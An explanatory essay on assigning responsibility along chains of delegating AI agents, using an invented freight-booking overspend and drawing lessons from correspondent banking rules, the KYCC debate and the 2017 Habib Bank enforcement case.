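# Responsibility along chains of delegating AI agents, with lessons from correspondent banking

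## How agents hire agents, and how banks act for other banks

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling software, spending money or instructing others. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can stop it. A company that runs its own purchasing agent is both, while a traveller who uses a travel firm's booking agent is only the principal.

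AI agents now pass work to other agents, which may pass it on again. If an agent far down the chain causes a problem, the principal may never have heard of that agent or the firm behind it. Banks have had a version of this problem for decades. A bank that makes payments for a foreign bank also indirectly serves the foreign bank's customers, some of which are banks with customers of their own. A long record, including costly failures, shows how far down the chain a bank must look and what happens when it doesn't look far enough.

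### Chains inside one company and chains across several

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), uses responsibility to distinguish delegation from merely splitting a job into parts. Whoever delegates a task also assigns authority to carry it out, and with that authority comes accountability for the result. A purchasing agent delegates in this sense when it tells another agent to find a supplier and agree terms, but a program that calls a subroutine to sort a list does not.

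In a delegation chain, a principal instructs one agent, that agent instructs another, and so on. Each handover is called a hop. A sub-agent is an agent engaged by another agent rather than directly by the principal.

Many chains stay inside one company. For example, a coordinating agent might receive a request for a market report and divide it among sub-agents that search, analyze the data and draft the text. The company operates all of them, so it can keep every log, read every instruction and halt any agent. If the report is wrong, the company bears the cost whichever sub-agent made the mistake, so it needs to identify the faulty one for repairs but not to settle who pays.

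Most of that is lost when a chain crosses company lines. Each firm keeps its own logs, has contracts only with the firms next to it in the chain, and may have good commercial reasons for not telling the customer which subcontractors it uses. Protocols for such chains already exist. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, list Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents find and coordinate with one another, its Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's authorisation to bounded actions, and Coinbase's x402, which moves the money. None of the three determines whether the agent at the end of the chain did what the principal wanted.

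Tomašev and colleagues use transaction cost economics, the theory of why firms do some work in-house and buy in the rest, to explain why an agent would hire an outside agent. An agent can do the task itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, give it to an outside agent it has come to trust, or try one it has never worked with. These options differ in price and level of confidence. An outside agent that takes the task then has the same choice, and the first agent may have no say in what it picks.

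Long chains can also spread misunderstandings. Management theorists call the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them the "zone of indifference". Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety training and system instructions set this zone in current AI systems, so a request that breaks no hard rule goes through. A small misunderstanding at the first hop can then travel the whole chain, with each agent acting as an "unthinking router". Their argument is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with human organisations, not on experiments.

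### A $14,000 freight booking

In an invented example, a manufacturer tells its AI purchasing agent, A, to buy a batch of parts and have them delivered for no more than $10,000 in freight. A engages B, a sourcing company's agent. B engages C, a freight brokerage's agent, and C engages D, a shipping line's agent. That makes four hops, the first from the manufacturer to A and the other three between companies. D then commits the manufacturer to an irrevocable booking at $14,000.

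These facts have several possible explanations. B may have rewritten the request as "arrange delivery by the 15th" and left out the limit. C may have received the limit and treated it as a target. D may have seen the $10,000 limit and booked anyway. Or A may have put the limit in a free-text note that B's software never reads. The manufacturer can't tell which of these happened, because it has only a confirmation for $14,000.

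The booking is irrevocable, so by the time the manufacturer learns of a mistake, it can't use the simplest remedy, undoing the act, as it could with a draft. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues name financial trades, database deletions and emails to outsiders as tasks that need tighter control than reversible ones.

### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

The manufacturer will want to know who is responsible, and that runs together at least four questions.

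The manufacturer authorised up to $10,000 for freight. D's understanding of what it was permitted to do depends on what reached it through A, B and C.

Attribution means establishing which party or agent did what, and which act produced the harm. D acted last, by placing the booking, but if B left out the price ceiling, that omission explains the price.

C could have questioned a freight order that arrived with no price limit, and A could have required B to come back for approval before doing anything irrevocable. Neither caused the overspend by not checking, and whether either had a duty to check depends on contracts, law and trade custom.

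The shipping line wants its $14,000. The manufacturer, one of the three other firms or an insurer may have to pay the extra $4,000, and whoever pays may not be the one who made the mistake. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty.

The answers can easily point to four different parties. In the version where B left out the ceiling, D kept within the instructions it received, B caused the overspend, and C perhaps should have asked. The manufacturer may still pay most of the bill if the sourcing company's contract caps that company's liability at a $300 fee.

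De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan divide responsibility more finely, into authorisation, execution, performance, attribution, loss and settlement. They are proposing a protocol to fill the gap they describe, so they have an interest in the gap being large, but the distinctions do not depend on the protocol. Execution (what the agent did) and performance (whether that met the obligation) are worth treating as separate questions of fact. Loss and settlement together cover who pays. The six include no separate category for a duty to check, which a banker would find striking because most of the rules on correspondent banking concern that duty.

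De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's best point is that an agent can hold valid authorisation, make a valid payment to an honest merchant, receive exactly what it ordered, and still leave its user worse off because it ordered the wrong thing. If D had booked to the wrong port at $9,500, well under the ceiling, a check on spending authority would have approved the booking.

### How one bank pays through another

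A correspondent bank provides accounts and payments to another bank, usually a foreign one. Its direct customer is called the respondent bank. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets the global standard for anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which require banks to know their customers and report suspicious activity. Its *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016) confines the term to ongoing, repeated dealings and notes that large international banks typically act as correspondents for thousands of others. The business exists because most payment systems are domestic and work in a single currency, as Rice and von Peter point out in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020). A bank that wants to pay in dollars but has no presence in the United States needs a bank there to hold an account for it.

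Suppose an importer abroad owes $50,000 to an American supplier. The importer's bank, the respondent, has a dollar account at a bank in New York, the correspondent. The supplier's bank has an account at the same New York bank. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a body of central banks, has published a standard description of such a payment. CPMI's *Correspondent banking* (2016) has eight steps, and without the two in which banks merely update their own records of balances held elsewhere, six remain:

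1. The respondent takes $50,000 from the importer's account.
2. The respondent sends a payment message to the correspondent.
3. The correspondent takes $50,000 from the respondent's account.
4. The correspondent adds $50,000 to the account of the supplier's bank.
5. The correspondent sends a payment message to the supplier's bank.
6. The supplier's bank adds the money to the supplier's account.

If the supplier's bank had no account at the correspondent, the correspondent could use a payment system to which both belonged, or the payment could pass through further correspondents. Either way, no cash crosses a border. Each bank changes the accounts of parties it deals with directly. The third step reduces the respondent's balance in New York, because the importer has no account there.

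The chain gains a bank if the importer uses a small savings bank that has an account with the respondent but none in New York. The savings bank takes the $50,000 from the importer and instructs the respondent. The respondent takes the money from the savings bank and instructs the correspondent, and the rest goes as before. The savings bank's use of the respondent's New York account is a nested relationship. *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions*, the FFIEC's manual for American bank examiners, calls the respondent in effect a "conduit" for the correspondent's services.

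The Basel Committee's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), guidance from the international committee of bank supervisors, treats nesting as an integral and generally legitimate part of correspondent banking, and as a way for regional banks to bring small local ones into the international system. But the correspondent ends up serving institutions it may not know. A nested relationship differs from a payable-through account, in which the respondent lets its customers operate the New York account directly, for instance by writing cheques on it. In a nested relationship, the savings bank can only ask the respondent to act.

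### A name in a message

The correspondent usually receives the payer's name in the payment message, and the requirements for payer details are growing. In June 2025, FATF adopted a standard under which cross-border payments between individuals above 1,000 dollars or euros must carry the sender's name, address and date of birth by the end of 2030 (FATF, 2025). FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation* makes the institution that takes the customer's instruction, at the start of the chain, responsible for verifying the payer's details.

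The correspondent therefore depends on what that first institution typed. It has never met the importer, who is normally in another country, and CPMI found that an upstream bank has great difficulty checking who is paying or why. Software can reject a message if a compulsory field is empty, but it cannot verify the name entered there. The correspondent can compare the name with sanctions lists and look for odd patterns, but according to CPMI it is almost impossible for an intermediary to catch a bank that sets out to deceive.

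For years, some payment messages did not carry the customer's name. Under the cover method, the first bank sent the customer's details straight to the last bank, while the money moved through the intermediaries on a separate bank-to-bank message, the MT 202. That message had no room for detailed customer information, so an intermediary might not realise that it was handling a customer payment. In 2009 the industry introduced the MT 202 COV, which copied the customer's details into the message the intermediaries see. But if a sender used the plain MT 202 instead, the payment looked like an ordinary transfer between banks. Cross-border payments have since moved to a newer data standard, ISO 20022, with the final changeover on 22 November 2025 (Swift, *Global financial community completes switch to ISO 20022*, 2025). The new messages hold richer and better-structured data, but somebody still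 has to enter it honestly.

Nesting adds another layer of trust. The respondent relies on the savings bank to identify the importer, and the correspondent relies on the respondent's message. If that message leaves out the savings bank, the correspondent has only indirect signs of its involvement. FFIEC mentions payments to or from countries where the respondent has no known business, in volumes well above the account's usual level. Outsiders cannot identify individual payment chains from CPMI's published message statistics either, even though these cover more than 200 jurisdictions.

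The correspondent can ask the respondent about a particular payment, although privacy law in the respondent's country may prevent the respondent from answering. Before any problem arises, the law generally requires the correspondent to check the respondent, and leaves the respondent to check its own customers.

### Which party corresponds to which

In the comparison with AI agents, the manufacturer is in the correspondent bank's position. It lets others use its spending authority, much as the bank lets others use one of its accounts. Each deals with a single counterparty but may suffer for what happens two or three steps down the chain.

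| Position | Freight example | Payment with one nested bank |
|---|---|---|
| Gives others access | Manufacturer, through its agent A | Correspondent bank |
| Direct counterparty | Sourcing agent B | Respondent bank |
| Counterparty's counterparty | Freight broker C | Nested savings bank |
| Far end of the chain | Carrier agent D | The savings bank's customer |
| What the others use | Authority to spend up to $10,000 on freight | The respondent's account at the correspondent |

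Each row of the table matches positions in the two chains, but instructions move through the rows in opposite directions. The importer's payment order starts at the bottom and moves up to the correspondent, which can still refuse it. The manufacturer's order starts at the top and moves down, and the manufacturer hears of the $14,000 booking only after it has been made. The comparison is provisional and covers only positions. Whether the duties that banks owe in those positions would do any good among software agents still has to be tested against the banking cases.

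## What a bank must know about its customer's customers

The New York correspondent in the $50,000 payment has never met the importer, and neither American law nor the international standard generally requires it to check who the importer is. Both require it to know the respondent well, to look in some cases for other banks using the respondent's account, and to ask questions when a payment seems wrong. American officials took almost six years to write these duties down. Nine years after that, they published a fact sheet telling banks that the duties were narrower than many believed.

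The American duties come from section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers US anti-money-laundering law, wrote the regulation that implements it, now numbered 31 CFR 1010.610.

The international standard is FATF's Recommendation 13 (reproduced by CFATF, its Caribbean counterpart), which countries put into effect through their own laws. Beyond the ordinary customer checks, a correspondent must understand every foreign respondent's business, reputation and supervision; assess its AML controls; get senior management's approval before opening the account; and be clear about which bank is responsible for what. Separate provisions cover customers who use the account directly and banks that have no physical presence. FATF's non-binding guidance of October 2016 breaks these requirements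 into steps.

### Checking the respondent

A correspondent that follows the FATF guidance first verifies the respondent's identity using reliable, independent sources and identifies its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The respondent may supply this information, but the correspondent must confirm it elsewhere, for instance in a company register.

The correspondent then has to understand the respondent's business. It asks which kinds of customer the respondent will serve through the New York account, and in which countries. It also asks how many payments to expect, of what size, and which of them the respondent regards as high risk, so that it can compare later payments with the answers. The correspondent searches court decisions, regulators' announcements and newspapers to learn how well the home country supervises the respondent and whether anyone has investigated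 it for money laundering.

Assessing the respondent's AML controls is harder. FATF wants the correspondent to confirm that independent auditors test those controls. For a riskier respondent, it suggests reading the audit, interviewing compliance officers and possibly visiting the bank. Senior management must approve the relationship before it begins. The simplified checks that banks may use for low-risk customers are never enough when a correspondent handles payments for a foreign bank's customers.

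FATF suggests starting an assessment of controls with a questionnaire from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. Years earlier, American banks had pressed FinCEN to accept questionnaires. FinCEN's 2006 proposal for high-risk respondents would have required a correspondent, where appropriate, to review "documentation" of the respondent's AML programme and consider whether the programme seemed reasonably designed to detect and prevent money laundering. Banks objected that the documents might exist only in the respondent's language, and that judging the programme's design amounted to an audit. One commenter feared that banks would become "policemen and regulators". The final rule, FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering Program* (2007), replaced "documentation" with "information", dropped the requirement to consider the programme's design, and allowed questionnaires as long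 as the answers let the correspondent assess the risk effectively.

Using a questionnaire made the duty easier to meet but also weaker, since the answers are mostly the respondent bank's description of itself. A correspondent in New York can confirm a licence or a court judgment, but it can't easily confirm that a compliance department abroad reads the alerts its software produces.

After opening an account for a foreign institution, American banks must periodically review whether the activity fits what they learned about the account's purpose. The FFIEC tells examiners that this does not ordinarily require scrutinising every transaction. FATF lets the frequency of reviews depend on risk, and mentions real-time payment monitoring for the riskiest respondents.

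### Looking for the banks behind the respondent

None of these steps would necessarily reveal the small savings bank that sends its customers' payments through the respondent's account. Section 312 addresses this for three classes of foreign bank:

- banks with an offshore licence, which bars them from dealing with the issuing country's citizens or in its currency;
- banks licensed by a country that an international body, with US agreement, has designated as non-cooperative on money laundering;
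- banks licensed by a country that the Treasury has singled out for special measures because of money-laundering concerns.

If the respondent belongs to one of these classes, the correspondent must take reasonable steps to find out whether the respondent holds accounts for other foreign banks that use the New York account. The classes are narrow, and when FinCEN completed the rule in 2007, no country was on the non-cooperative list. For every other respondent, the correspondent may weigh nesting in its general assessment, and FFIEC notes that it may choose to ask about it.

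FinCEN also had to decide how much the correspondent must find out. *USA PATRIOT Act Section 312* lists "the identity of those foreign banks" among the things to ascertain. The regulation requires names only "as appropriate", and FinCEN argued that the statute allows for this. Banks had complained that they might have to collect lists of every respondent's bank customers, and one pointed out that some countries' privacy laws could make this impossible. FinCEN answered that it did not generally expect lists. It expected correspondents to ask what kinds of bank the respondent served and to what extent those banks' payments went through the account, and to ask for names in the highest-risk cases.

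FinCEN did not give way on whether correspondents must look for nesting. When banks asked whether the whole provision was risk-based, it replied that a correspondent must take reasonable steps to determine whether nesting exists, however safe the respondent seems. Only the follow-up depends on risk. This is the best piece of drafting in the rule, because a correspondent can't judge the risk of a nested bank that it doesn't know about. If the search had also depended on apparent risk, a dangerous bank could have gone unnoticed behind a respondent that looked safe.

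FinCEN also made a smaller change to the proposal, which would have required the correspondent to "minimize" the risks it found. A commenter worried about how much work that implied and suggested "mitigate" instead, which FinCEN adopted. A bank told to minimize a risk can always do one more check, so the original word set no obvious limit on the work.

FATF's guidance is more detailed and doesn't limit nesting to particular classes of respondent. In the savings bank example, it would apply roughly as follows.

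| What FATF expects | What it would mean for the savings bank's payments |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of the nested relationship | The respondent tells the correspondent that other banks use the New York account |
| Known locations | The correspondent knows where the savings bank does business |
| All parties named in payment instructions | The message shows the savings bank as well as the importer and the respondent |
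| Measures to detect undisclosed nesting | The correspondent looks for payments that don't fit the respondent's own business, and follows up |
| A review of the respondent's controls | The correspondent learns how the respondent monitors the savings bank's payments, and whether it has the staff to do so |

The fourth expectation matters most when the respondent is careless or dishonest, since the other four rely on its cooperation. Habib Bank's New York branch failed to meet it when it did not detect nested accounts. In its advice on money-transfer firms, FATF adds that a separate account for nested business may help. If the respondent's own payments and the savings bank's payments run through different accounts, an unusual pattern in either is easier to spot.

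There is little evidence on whether the American rule changed much. FinCEN's *Special Due Diligence Programs for Certain Foreign Accounts* (2009) reviewed its early effects. Of 23,869 calls to the bureau's helpline over three years, 62 concerned the new rules or related topics. Reviewers also read 108 of the 7,231 suspicious activity reports that contained relevant terms, and could not link the extra scrutiny in them to the rules. Bank supervisors had trouble saying how many institutions the enhanced checks applied to, partly because the rule was so narrow and partly because most banks had already adopted such checks for their riskiest accounts. Supervisors had not yet completed a normal cycle of examinations, so the evidence was too thin to support FinCEN's conclusion that banks were generally carrying out the rules as intended.

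### The respondent's customers, as a group and one by one

Under FATF's guidance, a correspondent need not conduct due diligence on its respondent's customers, such as the importer, either when the relationship begins or later. But it must understand the markets and customer segments that the respondent serves. For example, it should know that the respondent mainly serves machinery importers, though it need not know which ones, or that many of the respondent's customers are money-transfer firms.

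FATF explains that a bank has no duty to check its customer's customers, by which it means "each individual customer". Financial Stability Board (2016), from the international body that coordinates financial regulators, summarises the guidance in the same terms.

Individual customers come into view when something looks odd. Suppose the respondent's customers usually send sums below $5,000, and the correspondent's software flags the importer's $50,000. The correspondent then sends the respondent a request for information, a question about that particular payment. It might ask:

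- how long the importer has been a customer, and whether the respondent rates it as high risk;
- who owns the importer, and where the money came from;
- what the importer is buying, and how it is connected to the supplier;
- whether the payment fits the account's history.

FATF maintains that such questions do not amount to due diligence on the importer. The distinction is sound, because the correspondent asks about one payment after an alert and doesn't build a file on every importer in advance. In practice, though, a respondent that receives fifty such requests a week may reasonably conclude that the correspondent wants to know all of the respondent's customers.

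The correspondent normally sends the request after the payment is complete, so the request does little to stop the $50,000. It is more useful for deciding whether to report the payment and how to treat the next one. The importer has no obligation to the correspondent, whatever the respondent does. If the respondent answers late or vaguely, FATF expects the correspondent to question whether it can manage its risks, which may lead to a suspicious transaction report and a reassessment of the whole relationship.

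A written agreement can settle some of this beforehand. FATF suggests that it cover who else may use the account, any limits on the type or volume of payments, and how the respondent must deal with requests for information. American law does not require such an agreement.

FATF requires a correspondent to end a relationship whose risks it cannot manage, but says it should first consider refusing the payment, reporting it or restricting the service. The correspondent should also explain its concerns to the respondent's senior managers and consider giving the respondent time to find another bank. An American correspondent must have procedures that set out when to refuse an account, suspend payments, file a report or close the account if it cannot complete its checks. But if it receives a written termination notice from the government, it must end the relationship. The deadline is 10 business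 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §5318*.

### Customers who use the account directly

With a payable-through account, the importer could write a cheque directly on the New York account, so FATF expects more of the correspondent. The correspondent must have procedures that let it identify the account's ultimate user. It must also be satisfied that the respondent has checked the customers with direct access, monitors what they do, and can provide information about any of them on request.

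The American rule is more specific for the three classes of bank that section 312 singles out. The correspondent must, as appropriate, find out from the respondent who has authority to direct transactions through the account, where the money in it comes from, and who beneficially owns that money.

The importer is one step beyond the respondent whether it writes the cheque itself or asks the respondent to pay. The correspondent's duty is greater when the importer writes the cheque, because the importer can then move money without the respondent acting on each transaction. The respondent still checks the importer, and the correspondent must be able to see the results, but it does not have to interview the importer or inspect its identity documents.

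### Banks with no physical presence

Shell banks are banned. FATF defines a shell bank as one that has no physical presence in the country where it is incorporated and licensed, and does not belong to a regulated financial group under effective supervision. To have a physical presence, a bank must have people with real authority over it working in the country. An office with a local agent or a few junior employees is not enough.

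A correspondent must not deal with shell banks, and it must satisfy itself that its respondents do not let shell banks use their accounts. The second requirement concerns the respondent's customers and, like the American duty to find out whether nesting exists, does not vary with risk. A flat ban is workable because the correspondent only has to judge whether a nested bank has a real office and management or a supervised parent, not whether it is honest.

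A US bank can protect itself under the shell-bank rules by collecting a certification from the respondent and renewing it every three years. One commenter on FinCEN's 2006 proposal suggested using the same form for the enhanced checks under section 312. FinCEN allowed banks to add questions to the form, but warned that the legal protection would not cover the enhanced checks and that waiting up to three years for fresh information might not be reasonable.

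### The dispute over KYCC

The phrase "know your customer's customer", or KYCC, appears in neither section 312 nor Recommendation 13, but many banks believed that supervisors expected it. FATF lists confusion over the term among the reasons banks were closing correspondent accounts, along with low profits, fines and the cost of compliance. It also describes a "cascade", in which respondents drop their own riskiest customers to keep their correspondents.

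On 30 August 2016, the US Treasury and four bank regulators tried to correct the impression that banks must investigate their customers' customers. Their *Joint Fact Sheet on Foreign Correspondent Banking* (2016) states, as banks had wanted, that there is "no general requirement" to conduct due diligence on a foreign bank's customers. But it adds that a bank should consider how much it needs to know about the foreign bank's markets and types of customer, and may have to ask about the activity behind particular payments to comply with the rules on sanctions and suspicious activity.

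The agencies also tried to calm fears of punishment. They pointed out that about 95% of the compliance deficiencies they found ended without an enforcement action. The largest penalties had generally followed serious violations over a long period, which in the sanctions cases often involved deliberate evasion.

Opinions differed on who had caused the confusion. Charity & Security Network called the fact sheet an attempt to dispel a myth about customers' customers. Money Laundering News (2017), a lawyers' blog, described the agencies as correcting a problem "at least in part one of their own creation". The agencies also faced outside pressure. Debevoise's *Regulatory Focus on AML Continues* (2016) mentions that the Wall Street Journal linked the fact sheet to criticism from Christine Lagarde, then head of the International Monetary Fund, who warned that US banks' retreat could disrupt many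 emerging markets.

The public record doesn't show whether supervisors really expected KYCC, because examiners deliver most of their criticism in confidential reports and letters. The 95% figure doesn't help much either, because it measures how many deficiencies ended without formal action, not what examiners demanded before they considered a deficiency fixed.

The banks' complaint has some support in FinCEN's explanation of the 2007 rule. One commenter worried that a provision FinCEN called risk-based would become mandatory in practice. Another asked whether correspondents would have to monitor and report on the banks behind their respondents. FinCEN replied that a separate duty already covered this. A bank must report activity through any of its accounts that it knows, suspects or has "reason to suspect" is illegal, and that activity may involve the respondent's own bank customers. FinCEN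 cited enforcement actions from 2005 against the American branches of Arab Bank and ABN Amro.

A correspondent has no duty to investigate the importer in advance, but it can be penalized for failing to report an importer it should have suspected. It may not learn what it should have suspected until an examiner reviews the payment. The regulators described the written rules accurately, but a cautious bank still had good reason to check more than the rules required, or to close the account.

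The instructions to examiners became slightly milder. The fact sheet says banks "should" consider how much customer information they need, while FFIEC's manual, which cites the fact sheet, says they "may" consider how useful that information would be.

### Names that travel with the payment

The correspondent gets some information about the importer without asking. FATF's Recommendation 16 requires details of the payer (the originator) and the payee (the beneficiary) to accompany a payment. *FATF's Revised Travel Rule*, from CGAP, explains that the banks involved must collect these details and pass them on so that other institutions in the chain and law enforcement can use them.

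The revision that FATF (2025) announced that June standardised the payer's details and also settled that the chain begins with the institution that takes the customer's instruction. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it ends with the institution that holds the payee's account or hands over cash. If the importer uses the savings bank, the chain starts there and not at the respondent, even though the respondent is the correspondent's only customer in the transaction. FATF also wanted to clarify who must ensure that the details stay unchanged along the chain.

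Banks often offset the payments they owe each other and transfer only the difference. Mayer Brown notes that this net settlement need not carry details of the customers behind it, although each underlying payment still must. A correspondent that handles only the settlement could therefore see just a single transfer between two banks. According to AMLP Forum, Wolfsberg guidance on payment companies raises a related concern about bundled cross-border payments and stresses that messages should contain complete and accurate information.

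FATF is still working out the practical details. In June 2026, a year after agreeing the revised standard, it opened a consultation on draft guidance. Some payment systems now offer to store the customer's details centrally and put only a reference to them in the message. In the explanatory memorandum, FATF (2026) asked how banks could then screen for sanctions and monitor transactions. It also asked how feasible it is to verify a payer's address from reliable sources. Another worry is that "virtual" account numbers could disguise the country in which an account is held.

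The payee's bank must now also carry out an "alignment check" to help catch payments that are going to the wrong person. The revised standard gives three options for this check. The consultation closed on 21 August 2026 (FATF, 2026).

### Other changes up to December 2026

Recommendation 13 itself appears not to have changed. The list of amendments that accompanies the Recommendations, FATF (2012), runs from 2013 to February 2025 and shows no amendment to Recommendation 13. At its June 2026 plenary, FATF (2026) changed Recommendation 6 so that sanctions would not block humanitarian aid. The Basel Committee's guidelines, consolidated in January 2026, still use the definition of correspondent banking from FATF's 2016 guidance.

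The more relevant changes, which FATF adopted in February 2025, require supervisors to take account of what a bank has already done to reduce its risks, in order to avoid "overcompliance" (FATF 2025). In doing so, FATF comes close to conceding the banks' complaint about KYCC, though the changes apply to AML supervision in general.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to reform the American rules on AML programmes. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Regulations With Bank Regulators Making Coordinated Proposals* reports that regulators would generally bring a significant enforcement action only if a bank had failed to establish a programme, or had significantly or systemically failed to maintain it. Banking regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking such action. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* gives 9 June 2026 as the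 deadline for comments and an effective date 12 months after a final rule, so the changes would not take effect before June 2027. The proposal would do more about banks' fear of penalties than the 2016 fact sheet did, because it would limit when regulators use their powers rather than describe how they had used them.

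## Habib Bank and the nested accounts its New York branch did not see

In September 2017 Habib Bank, the largest bank in Pakistan, agreed to pay $225 million and give up its licence to operate in New York. Among other failings, its New York branch had been clearing dollars for foreign banks that the branch's managers did not know about.

Habib opened the branch in 1978, mainly to clear dollar payments, and in 2015 the branch handled about $287 billion of them for other banks. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) licensed the branch. According to Clifford Chance's *Habib Bank to Pay $225M Fine and Close Its New York Branch* (2017), Habib promised DFS and the Federal Reserve in 2006 to repair its anti-money-laundering controls, and had to make new promises in 2015. After an examination in 2016, DFS gave the branch the lowest possible rating.

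### From Malaysia to New York

Al Rajhi, the largest private bank in Saudi Arabia, made dollar payments through an account at Habib's head office in Pakistan. Several of Al Rajhi's affiliates, including those in Malaysia and Jordan, used the account too. A dollar payment by a customer in Malaysia could therefore go from the Malaysian affiliate to Al Rajhi's account at Habib's head office, then to Habib's New York branch, and from there into the American payment system. The affiliate was in the same position as the small savings bank in the $50,000 payment.

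DFS alleged that the branch's managers did not know about this. According to Paul, Weiss' *New York DFS Pursues $630 Million Fine Against Bank* (2017), the department charged that neither the branch's file on Al Rajhi nor its correspondence mentioned the affiliates' payments, and that the monitoring software did not catch them.

Al Rajhi accounted for about 24% of the branch's transactions from 2014, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's report of the charges. Habib's chief executive, Nauman Dar, replied that the bank had handled only money sent home by Pakistanis working in Saudi Arabia, and that it had ended the relationship that July. But if the branch expected wages from Saudi Arabia, payments from Malaysia and Jordan should have looked odd.

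The branch could also have asked Habib's head office, which had the account on its books. Instead, according to DFS, it used the head office's screening as an excuse for its own lax checks, even though that screening appeared to be at least as weak. Habib ran two successive links of this chain and still missed what was passing through them.

### How the checks failed

Screening software raises an alert when it matches a name to the US Treasury's sanctions list or finds an unusual pattern, and an employee then reviews the alert. DFS found faults at every stage of this process.

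The software can't match a missing name to a sanctioned one, so it passes the payment. More than 13,000 transactions went through the branch with messages that lacked essential details, such as who was ultimately paying or receiving the money. The final order, in Clifford Chance's summary, describes the messages only as potentially incomplete. Habib also combined several payment messages into one, which prevented proper screening of the individual payments.

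DFS believed that some of the omissions were deliberate, a practice known as wire-stripping. Its examples included a payment of about $107,000 to a person on the sanctions list and another involving a sanctioned Chinese weapons manufacturer. But the software could also miss names that were in the messages, as when the search term "Embassy of Pakistan" failed to catch "Pakistan Embassy".

Habib's "good guy" list was an allow-list, a list of customers whose payments skip a check because the bank considers them low-risk. Such lists can save staff from repeatedly clearing false alarms about a customer who shares a name with a sanctioned person. But 154 terms on Habib's list were identical to entries on the sanctions list. As a result, the branch failed to screen more than 4,000 transactions worth over $250 million. According to American Banker's *Pakistan’s top bank to pay $225 million, end U.S.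 operations*, the list included an identified terrorist, an international arms dealer and an Iranian oil shipper.

The allow-list overrode the sanctions list, so the software skipped some of the names that most needed checking. But the $250 million is the value of the unscreened payments, and some of the people behind them may only have shared a name with someone on the sanctions list.

With the 855 "batch-waived" alerts, the process failed at the last stage. The software flagged the payments, but branch staff cleared the alerts without reviewing them or giving a reason. A manager who looked only at the number of alerts closed would have thought the system was working well.

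The allow-list is the more dangerous of these two failures. Batch clearing leaves a record of alerts that an examiner can count and reopen, whereas an exempt payment never produces an alert. Either failure could easily happen with AI agents. The manufacturer in the freight example might exempt the sourcing company's agent from spending checks because its first fifty orders were fine, or let an employee approve a long queue of agents' requests with one click.

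### The penalty and the bank's reply

On 24 August 2017 DFS charged Habib with 53 violations going back to 2007 and sought a penalty of up to $629,625,000. Habib publicly refused to settle, which is rare for a bank facing DFS. Dar admitted mistakes but called the fine disproportionate, and explained that DFS had calculated it by charging for each violation by the day. The bank complained that DFS was ignoring two years of "sincere and extensive remediation measures". It also argued that the penalty was "time-barred" (Hamblin, 2017, *Regulatory action forces Pakistani private bank out of US*).

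Two weeks after the charges, Habib settled for a little over a third of the sum. DFS had not asked for the licence in its charges, but Habib had already decided to leave New York. An outside consultant still had to review the branch's past dollar payments, and DFS could seek further penalties if the review turned up new violations.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether DFS gave the bank too little credit for its repairs, because the case settled before the hearing, and a DFS official would have presided there anyway. But Habib conceded in the settlement that it had failed to maintain an effective AML and sanctions programme and had violated its earlier agreements. Its repairs may have been sincere but inadequate.

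### Was Habib punished for not knowing its customer's customers?

In the order, DFS faulted Habib for moving billions of dollars for Al Rajhi without information about Al Rajhi's customers. Clifford Chance thought this criticism contradicted FATF's recent reassurance on KYCC and added to the confusion.

This is fair as a criticism of the wording. A compliance officer at another bank could not tell whether DFS wanted the names of Al Rajhi's customers or only a description of the kinds of customers it served.

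The objection fits the facts less well. The customers the branch overlooked included other banks, and FATF does expect a correspondent to look for undisclosed nested banks. Habib could have found the affiliates without learning any depositor's name in Malaysia or Jordan. DFS also criticised Habib for not thoroughly comparing Al Rajhi's actual payments with the expected ones, which is an ordinary check on a direct customer. Knowing more about the people behind the payments would not have fixed the "good guy" list either, because the bank already had the names on it.

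Habib has a slightly better argument under American law, because Al Rajhi doesn't obviously belong to any of the three classes of bank covered by section 312's strict duty to look for nesting. But Habib had agreed in the 2015 order to build controls that covered foreign banks' correspondent accounts, so its obligations went beyond the general rule. Its main faults were that it failed to detect the nested banks and that its screening didn't work.

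### What victims have to prove

DFS did not have to show that any money had reached a terrorist. It penalized Habib for controls that might let such a payment through, and the penalty was not compensation for anyone. Penalties can reach victims if the law provides a fund for them. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ordered the US government to put $629 million from a tobacco company's settlement into a fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Says Feds' $629M Settlement Belongs In Terror Fund*. (The resemblance to the sum DFS sought from Habib is a coincidence.)

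Americans injured by international terrorism can sue for damages under the Anti-Terrorism Act. In 2016 Congress extended liability to those who aid and abet an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance", or who conspire with the attackers. This applies only if an organisation that the US government has designated as terrorist committed, planned or authorised the attack.

In three joined cases, 370 people sued Habib over attacks in Afghanistan between 2010 and 2019. They alleged that Habib had served al-Qaeda's leaders, front organisations and fundraisers for decades, and they cited DFS's findings. Habib called the allegations "meritless", according to Dawn's *HBL faces liability in terror financing case in US*.

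In *King et al v. Habib Bank Limited*, the trial judge, Schofield (2022), dismissed the claims that Habib had itself committed acts of terrorism by providing banking services, but allowed the aiding-and-abetting and conspiracy claims to continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim.

Habib argued that the regulators' reviews had found only a heightened risk of terrorist payments through New York, not a specific payment. Its executives also swore that a later version of the report on the "good guy" list had withdrawn relevant findings. Both points could be very important at trial, but Schofield held that they were premature.

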